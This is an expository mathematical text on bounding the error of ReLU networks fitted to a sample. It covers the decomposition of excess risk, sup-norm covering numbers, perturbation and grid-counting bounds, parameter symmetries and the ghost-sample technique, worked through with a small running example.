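# Covering-number and Bernstein-inequality bounds on the error of neural networks fitted to a sample

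## Predicting the error of a network fitted to a sample

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm fits the network to a sample of inputs with known responses by adjusting the parameters until the network's outputs are close to those responses. The average error on the sample is easy to compute, but people usually want to know the average error on new inputs. The sample error tends to be lower, since the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make it small. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much the sample error understates the error on new inputs, usually in terms of the sample size and the richness of the set of networks available to the algorithm.

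Such theorems go back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who measured the richness of a set of classifiers by a whole number, the VC dimension. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work. For networks that predict a number rather than a category, one standard method combines covering numbers (how many functions are needed to approximate every function in a set to a given accuracy) with Bernstein's inequality (a bound on how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray from its mean). *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) uses this method, and the setting below is essentially the one in that paper. The resulting bound gives the rate at which the error falls as the sample grows, but for very large networks its numerical value is typically too big to be informative.

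### The regression problem

The data are $n$ independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ from one distribution. Each $X_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and

$$Y_i = f_0(X_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Nobody knows the regression function $f_0$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is independent of the inputs and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting $f(X)$ when the response turns out to be $Y$ costs the squared loss $(Y - f(X))^2$. The *risk* of $f$ is its expected loss on a new pair, and the *empirical risk* is its average loss on the sample:

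$$\mathcal L(f) = \mathbb E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big], \qquad \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - f(X_i))^2 .$$

Expand the square in the risk. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero and is independent of $X$, which leaves $\mathcal L(f) = 1 + \mathbb E[(f(X) - f_0(X))^2]$. The 1 is the variance of the noise, and no predictor can get below it. So $f_0$ has the smallest possible risk, and the *excess risk* of any other function is its expected squared distance from $f_0$:

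$$R(f) = \mathcal L(f) - \mathcal L(f_0) = \mathbb E\big[(f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big].$$

When $f$ itself depends on the sample, $R(f)$ is random, and the bounds concern its average over samples.

The candidates are ReLU networks. A ReLU unit replaces a negative number by 0 and leaves a positive one alone, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$. With two hidden layers the network computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\sigma(W_0 x - v_1) - v_2\big),$$

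where the $W$'s are matrices of weights and the $v$'s are vectors of shifts. The class $\mathcal F$ contains every such function, for one fixed architecture, whose weights and shifts all lie in $[-1, 1]$ and whose outputs lie in $[0, F]$ for every input. The target $f_0$ also takes values in $[0, F]$. An *empirical minimiser* is a member of $\mathcal F$ with the smallest empirical risk. One always exists here, because the empirical risk is a continuous function of parameters that range over a closed and bounded set.

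The running example is a small network with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and 1 output. It has $20 + 100 + 10 = 130$ weights and 20 shifts, so 150 parameters in all (the output has no shift of its own). The example uses $F = 1$ and noise variance 1. The restriction on the outputs matters because the raw output could reach 310 with weights as large as 1, and the class includes only the parameter settings whose output stays between 0 and 1 on the whole unit square.

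The example is a noisy problem. The signal lies in $[0,1]$, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the noise variance is at least four times the signal variance. The same range limits the excess risk of every function in the class to at most 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. It also limits the excess risk of the constant function 1/2, which belongs to the class and requires no data, to at most 1/4.

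### Why the training error comes out too low

Fix a function $f$ before any data arrive. Each term of its empirical risk has expectation $\mathcal L(f)$, so the average does too, and the empirical risk of a fixed function is unbiased. For the empirical minimiser $\hat f$ the argument fails at its first step, since $\hat f$ depends on the very pairs in the average. The direction of the error is easy to get. By definition $\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) \le \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)$ for every $f$ in the class. Take expectations, then the smallest right-hand side:

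$$\mathbb E\,\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathcal L(f) \;\le\; \mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\hat f).$$

On average, the risk of the best network in the class is at least the chosen network's training error and at most the chosen network's risk.

In the extreme case, there is nothing to learn. Suppose the responses are 100 fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and each predictor is a list of 0s and 1s generated by separate fair coin flips. With these values, the squared loss counts mistakes. Every predictor has risk 1/2, and each makes about 50 mistakes on the sample, give or take 5. The best of 10 predictors makes about 42 mistakes on average, the best of 1,000 about 34, and the best of a million about 26. Reporting only the best of the million would therefore suggest an accuracy of about 74%, although its accuracy on new flips would be 50%.

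The result for coins holds more generally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contains a short proof that, for $N \geq 2$ independent scores with a common distribution function $G$, the expected maximum exceeds the common mean by $\int (G(x) - G(x)^N)\,dx$, which is positive whenever the scores vary. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public ranking of 173 language models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the paper estimates that selection accounted for 0.9 percentage points of this. Across 14 benchmarks, the same correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

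How fast does the bias grow with the number of candidates? Petersen and Zech, in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), prove the standard answer for a finite class. If losses lie in an interval of length $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ all $N$ candidates at once satisfy

$$|\mathcal L(f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)| \le C \sqrt{\frac{\log N + \log(2/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

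For the 1,000 coin predictors, the right side is 0.23 at 95% confidence, while the winner's actual gap averages about 0.16. With a million predictors, the right side rises only to 0.30 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. This slow growth is why the bound can still be useful for large classes.

But a network class is infinite, so a bound that grows with the logarithm of the class's size can't be applied directly. The argument still works because most of the networks are near copies of each other. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) illustrate how much this matters in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They chose the best of eight configurations of one language model on a multiple-choice test, using 64 questions in total. The winner's score overstated the best true accuracy by 18.9 points when each configuration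 got its own 8 questions, and by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64.

Using eight times as many questions would by itself reduce the noise by a factor of about 2.8. Part of the remaining improvement comes from correlation, since configurations tend to get the same questions wrong, and errors common to all candidates cannot change which one wins. Networks fitted to a sample are correlated too, because every candidate is evaluated on the same data and two networks with almost equal outputs have almost equal empirical risks. The relevant count is therefore the number of networks that can be told apart at some resolution.

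In the regression model the bias has two sources, and it pays to separate them early. Write $R_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_i (f(X_i) - f_0(X_i))^2$ for the squared distance from $f_0$ at the sample inputs. Expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f)\big] = \mathbb E\big[R(\hat f) - R_n(\hat f)\big] + \mathbb E\Big[\frac2n \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i \hat f(X_i)\Big].$$

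The first term on the right accounts for the fact that $\hat f$ may be closer to $f_0$ at the inputs in the sample than elsewhere. The second measures how much $\hat f$ has fitted the noise, and would be zero for a fixed function. For ordinary least squares with $k$ coefficients and noise variance 1, the second term is exactly $2k/n$. With $k = 150$, that is 0.3 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.03 for $n = 10{,}000$. The running example is not linear in its 150 parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the second term should be roughly on the scale of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations.

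### Three parts of the excess risk

Real training rarely ends at an exact empirical minimiser. From here on let $\hat f$ be whatever network in $\mathcal F$ the algorithm returns, and define the *optimisation gap*

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb E\Big[\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)\Big].$$

Now pick any fixed $f$ in the class and insert its risks between those of $\hat f$ and $f_0$:

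$$R(\hat f) = \big[\mathcal L(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f)\big] + \big[\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(f) - \mathcal L(f)\big] + R(f).$$

Take expectations. The second bracket contributes at most $\Delta_n$. The third contributes nothing, because $f$ is fixed and its empirical risk is unbiased. Choosing the best $f$ leaves

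$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f) \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) \;+\; \Delta_n \;+\; \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f)\big].$$

The *approximation error* $\inf_f R(f)$ is the excess risk of the best network in the class, which would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. We bound it by constructing networks that approximate smooth functions well, and this argument doesn't use probability.

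The optimisation gap $\Delta_n$ depends on the training algorithm. The bound includes it as a term, but its size has to come from a separate analysis of gradient descent. The term cannot be dropped, because Schmidt-Hieber also proves a lower bound on the excess risk of the form a constant times $\Delta_n$ minus a remainder. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also keeps the gap as a separate additive term, for a broader family of estimators, and notes that modern gradient methods often bring it close to zero. A network with zero training error has a gap of exactly zero, since the squared loss cannot go lower. But if the responses are noisy, such a network has also fitted the noise, and bounding its error then depends entirely on the remaining term.

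That term is the selection bias again, and it is the *stochastic error*, the part due to having only $n$ observations. The crude way to bound it is to take the worst deviation over the whole class, as in the finite-class inequality above, which yields something of order $\sqrt{\log N / n}$. A small rearrangement does better. Jiao and colleagues write the excess risk as

$$R(\hat f) = \Big\{2\big[\mathcal L(\hat f) - \widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f)\big] - R(\hat f)\Big\} + 2\big[\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\hat f) - \mathcal L(f_0)\big].$$

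The expectation of the last piece is at most twice the approximation error plus $2\Delta_n$. The terms in braces now penalize a function for its own excess risk, so a network far from $f_0$ makes the braces positive only if its empirical risk is too low by more than half of its excess risk, which is unlikely. For networks near $f_0$, a smaller error in the empirical risk is enough, but their fluctuations are small. Under suitable conditions the stochastic error then drops to order $\log N / n$. If $\log N/n$ is 0.01, the crude argument gives about 0.1 and the refined one about 0.01, constants aside. However, the refined argument puts a factor larger than 1 in front of the approximation error.

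### The shape of the bound

In words, the expected excess risk of the fitted network is at most a constant times the smallest excess risk in the class, plus a constant times the log of the covering number divided by the sample size, plus a constant times the resolution of the cover. A network that is not an exact empirical minimiser adds a constant times its optimisation gap:

$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f) \;\le\; C_1 \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) \;+\; C_2\,\frac{\log \mathcal N(\delta)}{n} \;+\; C_3\,\delta \;+\; C_4\,\Delta_n .$$

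Here $\mathcal N(\delta)$ is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every network in the class is within $\delta$ of one of them at every input. For ReLU networks, its logarithm is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor. The inequality holds for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so the statistician can choose $\delta$. A smaller value shrinks the third term and enlarges the second. Schmidt-Hieber's version has explicit constants, which depend on $F$ and on a free parameter that can bring $C_1$ close to 1 but makes $C_2$ larger. The published proof lacked some factors of $F$, which Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023) restored in *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*. The conclusion of the affected step still holds.

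Three tools produce the two middle terms. One is the cover, a finite list of $\mathcal N(\delta)$ functions. Replacing $\hat f$ by the nearest function on the list changes every loss by an amount proportional to $\delta$, which accounts for $C_3\delta$, and leaves only $\mathcal N(\delta)$ functions to control at once.

$R(\hat f)$ is an expectation, while $R_n(\hat f)$ is an average. The ghost sample makes them easier to compare. It is a second set of $n$ observations, independent of the first, that exists only in the proof. Averaging over it turns $R(\hat f) - R_n(\hat f)$ into a sum of $n$ terms, which are independent with mean zero for each function on the list.

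Bernstein's inequality then bounds the probability that such a sum is large, using both the variance of the terms and their maximum size. For a function with values in $[0, F]$, the variance of $(f(X) - f_0(X))^2$ is at most $F^2 R(f)$, so the averages for functions close to $f_0$ fluctuate very little. This turns $\sqrt{\log \mathcal N(\delta)/n}$ into $\log \mathcal N(\delta)/n$. The noise term $\frac2n\sum_i \varepsilon_i \hat f(X_i)$ can be bounded without Bernstein's inequality or a ghost sample. The cover reduces the problem to finitely many functions. Given the inputs, it is then enough to bound the largest of $\mathcal N(\delta)$ normal variables, whose expected square is at most $3 \log \mathcal N(\delta) + 1$.

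## Counting a network class: covering numbers in the sup-norm

The risk bound contains $\log \mathcal N(\delta)$, the logarithm of the number of functions in a cover. Estimating that number for a network class first requires an exact definition of distance.

The sup-norm distance between two functions is their largest difference over all inputs:

$$\|f - g\|_\infty = \sup_{x \in [0,1]^d} |f(x) - g(x)| .$$

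A *δ-cover* of $\mathcal F$ is a finite set of functions $g_1, \dots, g_N$, called *centres*, such that every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ lies within $\delta$ of at least one centre. The *covering number* $\mathcal N(\delta)$ is the size of the smallest δ-cover, and the *metric entropy* is the natural logarithm of $\mathcal N(\delta)$.

The sup-norm is a strict choice. It pays off because a function and its centre then give nearly equal predictions on any sample whatever, including the ghost sample, which nobody has drawn. (A cover that only has to be accurate at the sample points can be much smaller; the next section comes to it.)

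Must the centres belong to the class? Conventions differ. Schmidt-Hieber allows any function as a centre. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, and Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, require members. To see that it can matter, take a class with just two members, the constants 0 and 0.2, and let $\delta = 0.1$. The constant 0.1 covers both, but it is not in the class, and a cover from inside needs two centres. In general

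$$\mathcal N_{\text{outside}}(\delta) \;\le\; \mathcal N_{\text{inside}}(\delta) \;\le\; \mathcal N_{\text{outside}}(\delta/2).$$

For the right-hand inequality, we take an outside cover of radius $\delta/2$, discard every centre with no member of the class within $\delta/2$, and replace each remaining centre by such a member. Every $f$ in the class is within $\delta/2$ of an old centre, and so within $\delta$ of its replacement. Requiring the centres to lie in the class therefore at most doubles the radius for the same number of centres.

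*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) relies on this step for networks with bounded slope and unrestricted weights. The proof rewrites each network so that its parameters lie in a box, covers all networks with parameters in that box at half the radius, and then moves the centres back into the original class.

### A network with one weight

Ten functions are enough to cover the class $f_w(x) = \max(wx, 0)$, with $x$ in $[0,1]$ and one weight $w$ in $[-1,1]$, to within $\delta = 0.1$ in the sup-norm. Changing $w$ by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, and every $w$ lies within 0.1 of one of the ten grid values $-0.9, -0.7, \dots, 0.9$.

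But five of those weights are negative, and every negative weight gives the zero function. The distance between $f_w$ and $f_{w'}$ is $|\max(w,0) - \max(w',0)|$, so the class is equivalent to an interval of slopes from 0 to 1. The five functions $0.1x, 0.3x, \dots, 0.9x$ cover it, including the zero function. Four functions are too few, because at $x = 1$ the class takes every value between 0 and 1, and each centre covers a stretch of length at most 0.2. This argument does not depend on where the centres come from, so the answer is five under either convention.

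The metric entropy is therefore $\log 5 \approx 1.6$, and the grid gives $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Halving $\delta$ doubles both counts, which adds $\log 2$ to both logarithms. With $k$ weights, a grid gives about $k \log(1/\delta)$ plus a harder-to-bound term that accounts for weights in different layers multiplying each other.

### How far a change in the weights moves the output

We want to bound the difference between the outputs of two networks with the same architecture whose corresponding parameters differ by at most $\eta$. Let $p_0$ be the number of inputs, $p_1, \dots, p_L$ the widths of the $L$ hidden layers, and $p_{L+1} = 1$ the number of outputs. After layer $k$, let $M_k$ bound the absolute value of every unit in either network, and let $e_k$ be the largest absolute difference between corresponding units. At the input, $M_0 = 1$ and $e_0 = 0$.

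A unit in layer $k$ adds up $p_{k-1}$ terms, each at most $M_{k-1}$ because the weights are at most 1, and subtracts a shift of size at most 1. The ReLU does not enlarge the result. So $M_k = p_{k-1} M_{k-1} + 1$ will do. The difference between the two networks has two causes, which the following identity separates ($h$ and $h^*$ are the values arriving from the layer below):

$$W h - W^* h^* = W (h - h^*) + (W - W^*) h^* .$$

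The first term passes on the difference that already exists, multiplied by at most $p_{k-1}$. The second is the new difference from changing this layer's weights, at most $\eta\, p_{k-1} M_{k-1}$, and the shift contributes another $\eta$. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers,

$$e_k \;\le\; p_{k-1}\, e_{k-1} + \eta\,(p_{k-1} M_{k-1} + 1).$$

In the running example, with widths 2, 10, 10 and 1, the first hidden layer has $e_1 \le 3\eta$ and $M_1 = 3$. The second has $e_2 \le 10 \cdot 3\eta + 31\eta = 61\eta$ and $M_2 = 31$. The output has no shift, so the final difference is at most $10 \cdot 61\eta + 10 \cdot 31\eta = 920\eta$.

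This multiple is exact in the worst case. When every weight is 1 and every shift is $-1$, the input $(1,1)$ gives an output of 310, and moving every parameter toward 0 by a tiny $\eta$ lowers that output by almost exactly $920\eta$. However, the running example's class excludes this network. The argument doesn't use the limit on the outputs, so 920 may be far too large for the networks that remain.

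A closed formula needs a little rounding up. Because $M_{k-1} \ge 1$, the quantity $p_{k-1}M_{k-1} + 1$ is at most $(p_{k-1}+1)M_{k-1}$, so $M_k$ is at most the product of $p_\ell + 1$ over the layers below. Call this product $P_k$. Then $e_k \le k\,\eta\,P_k$, by induction:

$$e_k \;\le\; p_{k-1}(k-1)\,\eta\, P_{k-1} + \eta\, P_k \;\le\; (k-1)\,\eta\, P_k + \eta\, P_k .$$

Schmidt-Hieber includes the output layer in the product as well, which costs a harmless extra factor of 2, and states the result with one constant $V$:

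$$\|f - f^*\|_\infty \;\le\; (L+1)\,V\,\eta, \qquad V = \prod_{\ell=0}^{L+1} (p_\ell + 1).$$

In the running example, $V = 3 \cdot 11 \cdot 11 \cdot 2 = 726$, and the multiple is $3 \cdot 726 = 2{,}178$, which is slightly more than twice the true worst case.

### Rounding the weights and counting the grids

Now suppose that at most $s$ of the parameters are non-zero. To cover this class to within $\delta$, round every non-zero parameter to a grid on $[-1,1]$ and leave the zeros alone. The perturbation bound gives the grid size,

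$$\frac{\delta}{(L+1)V},$$

because a change of that much in every parameter moves the output by at most $\delta$. (This is the grid size in the correction by Schmidt-Hieber and Vu. The original proof had half of it, which would double the number of grid values and so miss the constant in the lemma.) The interval $[-1,1]$ has length 2, so each non-zero parameter has $2(L+1)V/\delta$ possible values.

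It remains to count the places where the non-zero parameters can sit. The architecture has at most $V$ parameters in total, so there are at most $V^s$ ways to choose $s$ of them. For exactly $s^*$ non-zero parameters, the number of rounded networks is then at most $(2(L+1)V^2/\delta)^{s^*}$. Summing over $s^* = 0, 1, \dots, s$ gives a geometric series, which is at most the next power. Take logarithms, and the result is Lemma 5 of Schmidt-Hieber:

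$$\log \mathcal N(\delta) \;\le\; (s+1)\,\log\!\left(\frac{2(L+1)V^2}{\delta}\right).$$

The lemma puts no limit on the outputs, while the regression class contains only networks with values in $[0,F]$. Any cover of the larger class also covers the smaller one, but rounding can push an output slightly above $F$ or below 0, so some centres may lie outside the smaller class. These centres can be truncated to $[0,F]$, which never moves them further from a function with values in that interval, and the rest of the proof requires nothing else of them. Halving $\delta$ in the lemma allows the centres to be chosen inside the class, but adds $(s+1)\log 2$ to the bound on the log covering number.

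In the running example $s = 150$, since the class allows every parameter to be non-zero. With $\delta = 1/100{,}000$, the argument of the logarithm is about $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ and its logarithm is 26.5, so the metric entropy is at most $151 \times 26.5 \approx 4{,}000$. Moving the centres inside the class would add 105 to this bound.

The 26.5 per parameter is the sum of $\log(1/\delta) = 11.5$ from the resolution, $\log(2 \cdot 3 \cdot 726) = 8.4$ from the perturbation bound, and $\log 726 = 6.6$ from the choice of positions. The bound depends only weakly on the resolution, and is still about 2,960 at $\delta = 1/100$, which is a thousand times coarser. The last term is unnecessary here, because every parameter may be non-zero and so there are no positions to choose. A plain grid on all 150 parameters is enough. With the exact multiple 920 in place of 2,178, and rounding to the nearest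 grid value, each parameter needs 92 million values, and the metric entropy falls to about $150 \times 18.3 \approx 2{,}750$.

### What depth, weight size and sparsity cost

Depth increases the bound because a deeper network has more parameters and needs a finer grid for each one. The grid must be finer because an error in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones. A network with $L$ hidden layers of width $W$ has about $W^2 L$ parameters, and $\log V$ is about $L \log W$, so apart from the resolution term the metric entropy bound is of order $W^2 L^2 \log W$.

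Adding a third hidden layer of 10 units to the running example increases the number of parameters by 73%, from 150 to 260, and more than doubles the bound from Lemma 5, from 4,000 to about 8,240. A network with a single hidden layer of 65 units also has 260 parameters, but its bound is only about 6,490.

The bound on the log covering number grows only logarithmically with the size of the weights. Ou and Bölcskei consider networks with $L$ weight matrices ($L = 3$ for the running example in their notation), width at most $W$, and parameters in $[-B,B]$ with $B \ge 1$. They show that changing each parameter by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $L(W+1)^L B^{L-1}\eta$. The interval to cover is also $B$ times longer than for $B = 1$, so $B$ adds $L \log B$ per parameter to the bound. In the running example, going from $B = 1$ to $B = 10$ adds about $150 \cdot 3 \cdot \log 10 \approx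 1{,}040$.

The argument also works for activation functions other than ReLU. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives a covering bound with the same structure for smooth activation functions. The steepest slope of the activation function (or 1, if that is larger) multiplies the width inside the logarithm, and the product is raised to the power $L$. Any activation function with a finite steepest slope therefore adds a constant per parameter per layer to the logarithm of the covering number.

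With no limit on the weights, the sup-norm covering number is infinite, even if the outputs are bounded. Take the functions $\min(kx, 1)$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$ on $[0,1]$. A tiny ReLU network computes each of them, and all have values in $[0,1]$. At $x = 1/(2k)$ the function with slope $k$ equals 1/2, while every steeper one on the list has already reached 1. Any two of these infinitely many functions are therefore at least 1/2 apart, so no finite list comes within 0.2 of all of them. This method needs some limit on the weights, unless the cover is measured differently.

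Sparsity is the one feature that acts outside the logarithm. The factor in front is $s$, the number of non-zero parameters, and the size of the full architecture matters only through $V$. Even that dependence can go. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, so at most $s$ units per layer are of any use, and Schmidt-Hieber can replace each hidden width by $s$ wherever $s$ is smaller:

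$$\log \mathcal N(\delta) \;\le\; (s+1)\,\log\!\left(\frac{2^{2L+5}(L+1)\,p_0^2\,p_{L+1}^2\,s^{2L}}{\delta}\right).$$

The class of all networks with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of any width and at most 150 non-zero parameters has metric entropy at most about 6,080 at $\delta = 1/100{,}000$. This is only 50% more than for the small network with 10 units per layer, which is how such a theory can allow more potential parameters than observations. But the estimator must return a network with few non-zero weights, and ordinary gradient descent has no particular tendency to do that.

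### How tight the count is

The bounds so far are all upper bounds. They may be loose, as in the one-weight example, and the regression bound built on them would then be loose too. Counting bits gives a crude check. If a computer stores each of the 150 parameters in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{4800}$ stored networks. A finite class covers itself, so the metric entropy of the stored networks is at most $4{,}800 \log 2 \approx 3{,}330$ at every resolution, which is below the 4,000 from Lemma 5.

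Ou and Bölcskei prove a general version of this for weights stored with $a + b$ bits, $a$ for the size and $b$ for the precision. Down to a certain resolution, these networks have the same metric entropy, up to constants, as networks with real-valued weights. Below that resolution, the metric entropy stays at order $W^2 L (a+b)$.

For real-valued weights one needs a proper lower bound, and the tool is a *packing*. Suppose the class contains $m$ functions that are all more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. No centre can be within $\varepsilon$ of two of them, so every $\varepsilon$-cover has at least $m$ centres. Ou and Bölcskei use packings to show that the grid count has the right order. For networks with at most $L$ weight matrices, width at most $W$ and parameters in $[-B,B]$ with $B \ge 1$, and for $\varepsilon < 1/2$,

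$$c\,W^2 L \log_2 \frac{(W+1)^L B^L}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; \log_2 \mathcal N(\varepsilon) \;\le\; C\,W^2 L \log_2 \frac{(W+1)^L B^L}{\varepsilon} .$$

The upper bound follows from the familiar rounding argument. The lower bound is new and requires $W$ and $L$ to be at least 60.

1. Look only at networks that ignore all inputs but the first, so that the problem becomes one about functions on $[0,1]$.
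2. Split $[0,1]$ into $N$ equal pieces and consider functions that start at 0 and are linear on each piece. At the end of each piece, choose the height from equally spaced levels between 0 and $E$. Two different functions of this kind agree up to some point and then separate, so there is a definite area between their graphs. If the levels are not too close together, all pairs are far enough apart, and the logarithm of the number of functions is about $N \log(E/(\varepsilon N))$.
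3. Show that networks can compute these functions with $N$ of order $W^2 L$. This is the crucial step, since it means that the network has about as many heights to choose freely as it has parameters.
4. With small weights, step 3 only works for a tiny height $E$. So use half of the layers to compute the function and the other half to magnify it. One layer of width $W$ with weights of size $B$ can multiply a value by about $BW/2$, and a number of such layers proportional to $L$ makes $E$ as large as $(BW)^L$ to some fixed power.

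Put the last two steps into the formula of step 2, and $W^2 L \log((W+1)^L B^L/\varepsilon)$ comes out, up to the constant.

The proof gives $C = 30$ and $c = 1/(4 \cdot 40^2 \cdot 120^2)$, roughly one in 92 million, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost 3 billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose these constants for convenience and did not try to improve them. The theorem shows how metric entropy scales with width, depth, weight size and resolution, which is what we need to derive rates, but it does not give a useful numerical estimate for a particular network. For the running example, the upper bound with $C = 30$ is about 170,000, some forty times the figure from Lemma 5.

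A subtler worry about step 4 is that the factor $(W+1)^L$, which produces the second power of the depth, might disappear once the outputs have to stay in a fixed range. The magnified functions take very large values, and the regression class excludes them.

Bounding the network outputs does not, in general, remove the second factor of $L$ from the metric entropy, and this follows from other results in the same paper. Consider all functions on $[0,1]$ with values in $[-1,1]$ and slope at most 1. Large enough networks with weights at most 1 approximate every one of them to within order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$, and cutting the network outputs off at $-1$ and 1 cannot make the approximation worse. The metric entropy of this set of functions at resolution $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $1/\varepsilon$, and any class that approximates the whole set to within $\varepsilon$ must have metric entropy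 of at least the same order at that resolution. Taking $\varepsilon$ of order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$ shows that the networks with bounded outputs have metric entropy of order at least $W^2L^2\log W$, which matches the upper bound.

For sparse networks, Ou and Bölcskei find that $\min(s, W^2L)$ replaces $W^2L$ in front of the logarithm in both the upper and lower bounds. The bounds still differ slightly inside the logarithm, where the lower bound has $\sqrt{s/L}$ instead of the width when $\sqrt{s/L}$ is smaller.

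### Different weights, same function

The one-weight example overcounted because many weights gave the same function. This happens systematically in every ReLU network. For example, the function $a \max(wx, 0)$, with both $a$ and $w$ in $[-1,1]$, equals $(aw)x$ for positive $w$, so it depends only on the product $aw$. At $\delta = 0.1$, a grid on the two weights needs steps of 0.1, which gives 20 values per weight and 400 combinations. But every function in the class has the form $cx$ with $c$ in $[-1,1]$, and ten of these cover the class.

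In a larger network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and shift by some $\lambda > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ does not change the function the network computes, because $\max(\lambda z, 0) = \lambda \max(z, 0)$. Each hidden unit therefore makes one dimension of the parameter space redundant. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their weights and shifts, also leaves the function unchanged.

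An earlier paper by Shen, *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023), used the swaps to tighten covering bounds. Deng and colleagues use both. With $S$ parameters, $H$ hidden units, and $G$ the number of ways to reorder units within their layers, a fully connected ReLU network satisfies

$$\mathcal N(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{S-H}, \qquad K = 12(L+1)\,(2B)^{L+2} \prod_{\ell=0}^{L} p_\ell ,$$

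for $B \ge 1$, inputs in $[0,1]^d$, and $L$ again the number of hidden layers. A plain grid has exponent $S$ and no division by $G$.

The reduction from $S$ to $S - H$ comes from rescaling every hidden unit so that one of its incoming parameters equals $B$ or $-B$ and therefore needs no grid. Rescaling one unit changes the weights of the next, so the scaling factors must keep every weight at most $B$ in absolute value. Let a connection with weight $\theta$ have length $\log(B/|\theta|)$, which is never negative, and let a shift count as a connection from the input. Each unit is rescaled by the factor $\lambda$ for which $\log\lambda$ is the length of the shortest route to it from the input. This route is no longer than the shortest route through any unit that feeds into it, which is equivalent to the rescaled weight being at most $B$ in absolute value. On the last connection of the shortest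 route the two lengths are equal, so the rescaled weight there is $B$ or $-B$. Units with no route from the input always output zero, so one can set their weights to zero.

To account for the reorderings, the proof uses a grid that is unchanged by any swap of units and keeps one grid point from each group of equivalent points. A few grid points have identical units, so their groups are smaller than $G$. The proof therefore uses Burnside's lemma to count the groups exactly before bounding the total.

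The running example has $H = 20$ hidden units, so the exponent drops by about 13%, from 150 to 130. There are $G = (10!)^2$ reorderings, and $\log G \approx 30$. At $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$ the closed formula gives a metric entropy of about 3,000. This is below the 4,000 of Lemma 5 but above the 2,750 from the plain grid, because the constant $K = 115{,}200$ is loose. Running the proof with the exact multiple 920 gives a fairer comparison. Rescaling lowers the grid's 2,750 by about 367, recording which incoming parameter sits at the limit adds about 53, and reordering subtracts 30, which leaves about 2,410.

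Further symmetries cannot lower the exponent again if each hidden layer has at least two units, because Deng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}$ for every such fixed architecture. They also prove that rescaling and reordering are the only smooth transformations of the whole parameter space (smooth in a technical sense called quasianalytic) that never change the function. For one hidden layer, the division by $G$ is also correct as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For deeper networks, they need to assume that almost all parameter settings are unique up to rescaling and reordering, and which deep architectures satisfy this assumption is an open question.

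The same paper shows the lost dimensions in a numerical experiment. For a small residual network (one whose blocks add their input to their output) with 637 parameters, it computes the derivative of the output with respect to every parameter at 5,096 inputs. The resulting matrix could have rank 637, but its singular values drop to rounding error right after the 625th. This indicates 625 independent directions of change, which equals $S - H$ for this network.

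Rescaling removes at most a fraction $1/k$ of the exponent, where $k$ is the average number of incoming parameters per hidden unit. The fraction is close to a third for one hidden layer and a single input. For a deep network of constant width $W$ it is about $1/(W+1)$, or 0.1% at a width of 1,000, and $\log G$ is then also small compared with the rest of the metric entropy. So for wide networks the plain count of parameters is nearly right.

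## The ghost sample: comparing the data with an independent copy

The ghost sample helps bound $\mathbb E[R(\hat f) - R_n(\hat f)]$, the first part of the stochastic error, by turning $R(\hat f)$ into an average like $R_n(\hat f)$. Write $h_f(x) = (f(x) - f_0(x))^2$ for the squared distance between $f$ and the regression function $f_0$ at $x$. Let $X_1', \dots, X_n'$ be new inputs with the same distribution as $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and independent of the whole real sample. We need no responses for them, because $h_f$ does not involve the noise.

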